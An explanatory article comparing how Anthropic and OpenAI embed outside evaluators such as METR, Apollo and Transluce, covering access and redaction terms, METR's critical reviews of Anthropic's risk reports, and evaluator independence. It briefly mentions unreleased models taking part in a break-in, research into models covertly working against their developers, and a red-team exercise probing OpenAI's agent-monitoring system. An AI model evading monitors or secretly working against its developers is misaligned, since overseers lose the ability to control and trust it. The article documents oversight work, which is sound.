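In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company, using models and records the public never sees. Anthropic gave six people from METR nearly the same access as its own risk team. Hours after Anthropic promised this access, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would provide the same. OpenAI then signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, but gave them much less freedom. OpenAI therefore copied Anthropic's promise but has so far delivered a weaker version.

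### Two and a half hours

On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged on X that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI in an X post about two and a half hours later, according to the posting times encoded in the posts' identification numbers. Elon Musk had posted in support of the idea before Altman did, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft added their support by the end of the next day. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, links to Amodei's and Altman's posts.

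Two and a half hours is too short to plan such a programme, so either OpenAI was already preparing one or Altman made the promise before anyone had worked out how to keep it.

OpenAI had worked with outsiders before, on independent tests going back to GPT-4 (OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). In early 2026 it also joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a pilot that gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Apollo Research wrote at the end of September that it had been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator for a couple of months, but it didn't name a company (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026).

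None of this shows that OpenAI had planned to treat outsiders like employees. Its 2025 contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. By contrast, METR staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, before the company made its pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The labs also had common reasons to act. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind July's Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both promised to work with external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The break-in and the accord would probably have led OpenAI to some kind of outside evaluation even without Anthropic's example, but they don't explain why Altman promised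 the same level of access on the same day.

### The terms compared

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic supplied equipment and office space. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. OpenAI introduced its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the non-profit Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

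| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its assessors | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo, plus staff from three other organisations | Stronger |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Whatever OpenAI agrees to for each assessment | Weaker |
| Talking to employees | About 15 interviews in the first assessment | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not pre-approved | Weaker |
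| Veto | None | None in Transluce's published terms, which give it editorial control | Equal |
| Redaction | Non-public information; METR may disclose that it happened | Non-public information; Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect | Equal |
| Unreleased models | General right to redact | Transluce may not publish any results | Weaker |
| Delay | METR published a week after finishing its first assessment | OpenAI can ask for one | Probably weaker |
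| Payment | None for the first assessment, but free use of models | None for Transluce, but free computing power | Equal |

The limits on the evaluators' access matter most. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said interviews "help you find your blind spots".

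Apollo also can't freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had failed during a training run, Apollo could report the failure only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

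Transluce's restriction on unreleased models is serious because such models took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another unreleased model, it could be unable to tell the public. It would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

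OpenAI's outside evaluations are more varied than Anthropic's. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company missed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

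More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which sets a higher standard than either lab meets. Under that standard, evaluators would have the same access as a senior employee doing the same work and could talk privately with staff. Labs could make only temporary redactions, for a few purposes such as security and intellectual property. Anthropic comes close on access, but both labs fall short on redaction because they can remove non-public information more generally.

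OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. The new terms also improve on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, because an assessor with editorial control no longer needs approval for its conclusions. So even a partial copy of Anthropic's measure gave outsiders more than they had before. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

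### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year when the company announced the new access. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

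In October METR published a harsher review of a different section of a later report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

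Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, which counts in its favour, although suppressing a critical review would have embarrassed a company that had just advertised its openness.

METR published the first assessment with deep access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks interviewing people at Anthropic and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

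The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's version of a general capability index gave a speed-up factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the factor to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

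METR also showed that Anthropic's public account had been misleading. Anthropic's public August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

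The public statement was technically consistent with that estimate, but "roughly two" would have been far more informative. The omission resembles the selective reporting that researchers found among electric utilities, and nobody could have noticed it without seeing the private report.

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for research automated by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so METR's finding may not have been the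 cause.

Still, METR's work was much more thorough than the chemical industry's third-party certification, which checked only management systems. METR examined the data behind a safety claim and publicly disagreed with part of it.

### What the other labs have to show

OpenAI's assessors had published their terms by early December, but no findings are publicly known. It is too early to hold this against them, since Transluce's six weeks were due to begin only that month and Apollo will publish two reports after its four-month pilot. Goodfire has promised to share findings as it goes, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

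The best published evidence from inside OpenAI comes from an earlier exercise, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR published the results on 22 October, seven months after a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic here too, but METR took part in both exercises and could have proposed the second itself.

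Google and Meta have done less than Anthropic and OpenAI, and xAI has done the least. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in February and March, but xAI did not. None of the three is known to have named an embedded evaluator since September, even though Musk and Hassabis both endorsed the idea.

### Who picks, pays and edits the evaluators

A company that chooses its own evaluators and can redact their reports still has a lot of control over the message. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the evaluators depend on the industry in less visible ways. They have ties that few people would accept in an oil-industry watchdog. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three.

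An evaluator that hopes to be invited back or hired also has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators' own independence standard cannot fix the problem of wanting to be invited back and overlooks pending job offers.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the organization received 32 percent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so the larger share came from a rival's employees, which might make the assessment too harsh as easily as too lenient. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

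The evaluators respond mainly by disclosing the conditions they work under. Transluce accepts no money that gives a funder editorial control, and it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy. Apollo considers the right to explain its limits publicly essential to its agreement. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

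METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November, and was still invited to stay. That record suggests more strongly than any policy could that Anthropic wanted more than praise. It doesn't prove that other evaluators would be as frank, or that METR would be if its access were at risk.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish the conclusions, but it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one, so they now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

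OpenAI's control over the scope of testing could make its programme even less informative. An outside test is a weak signal if a lab with something to hide can reduce its risk by refusing access to whatever would embarrass it. Transluce will partly address this by publishing what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.
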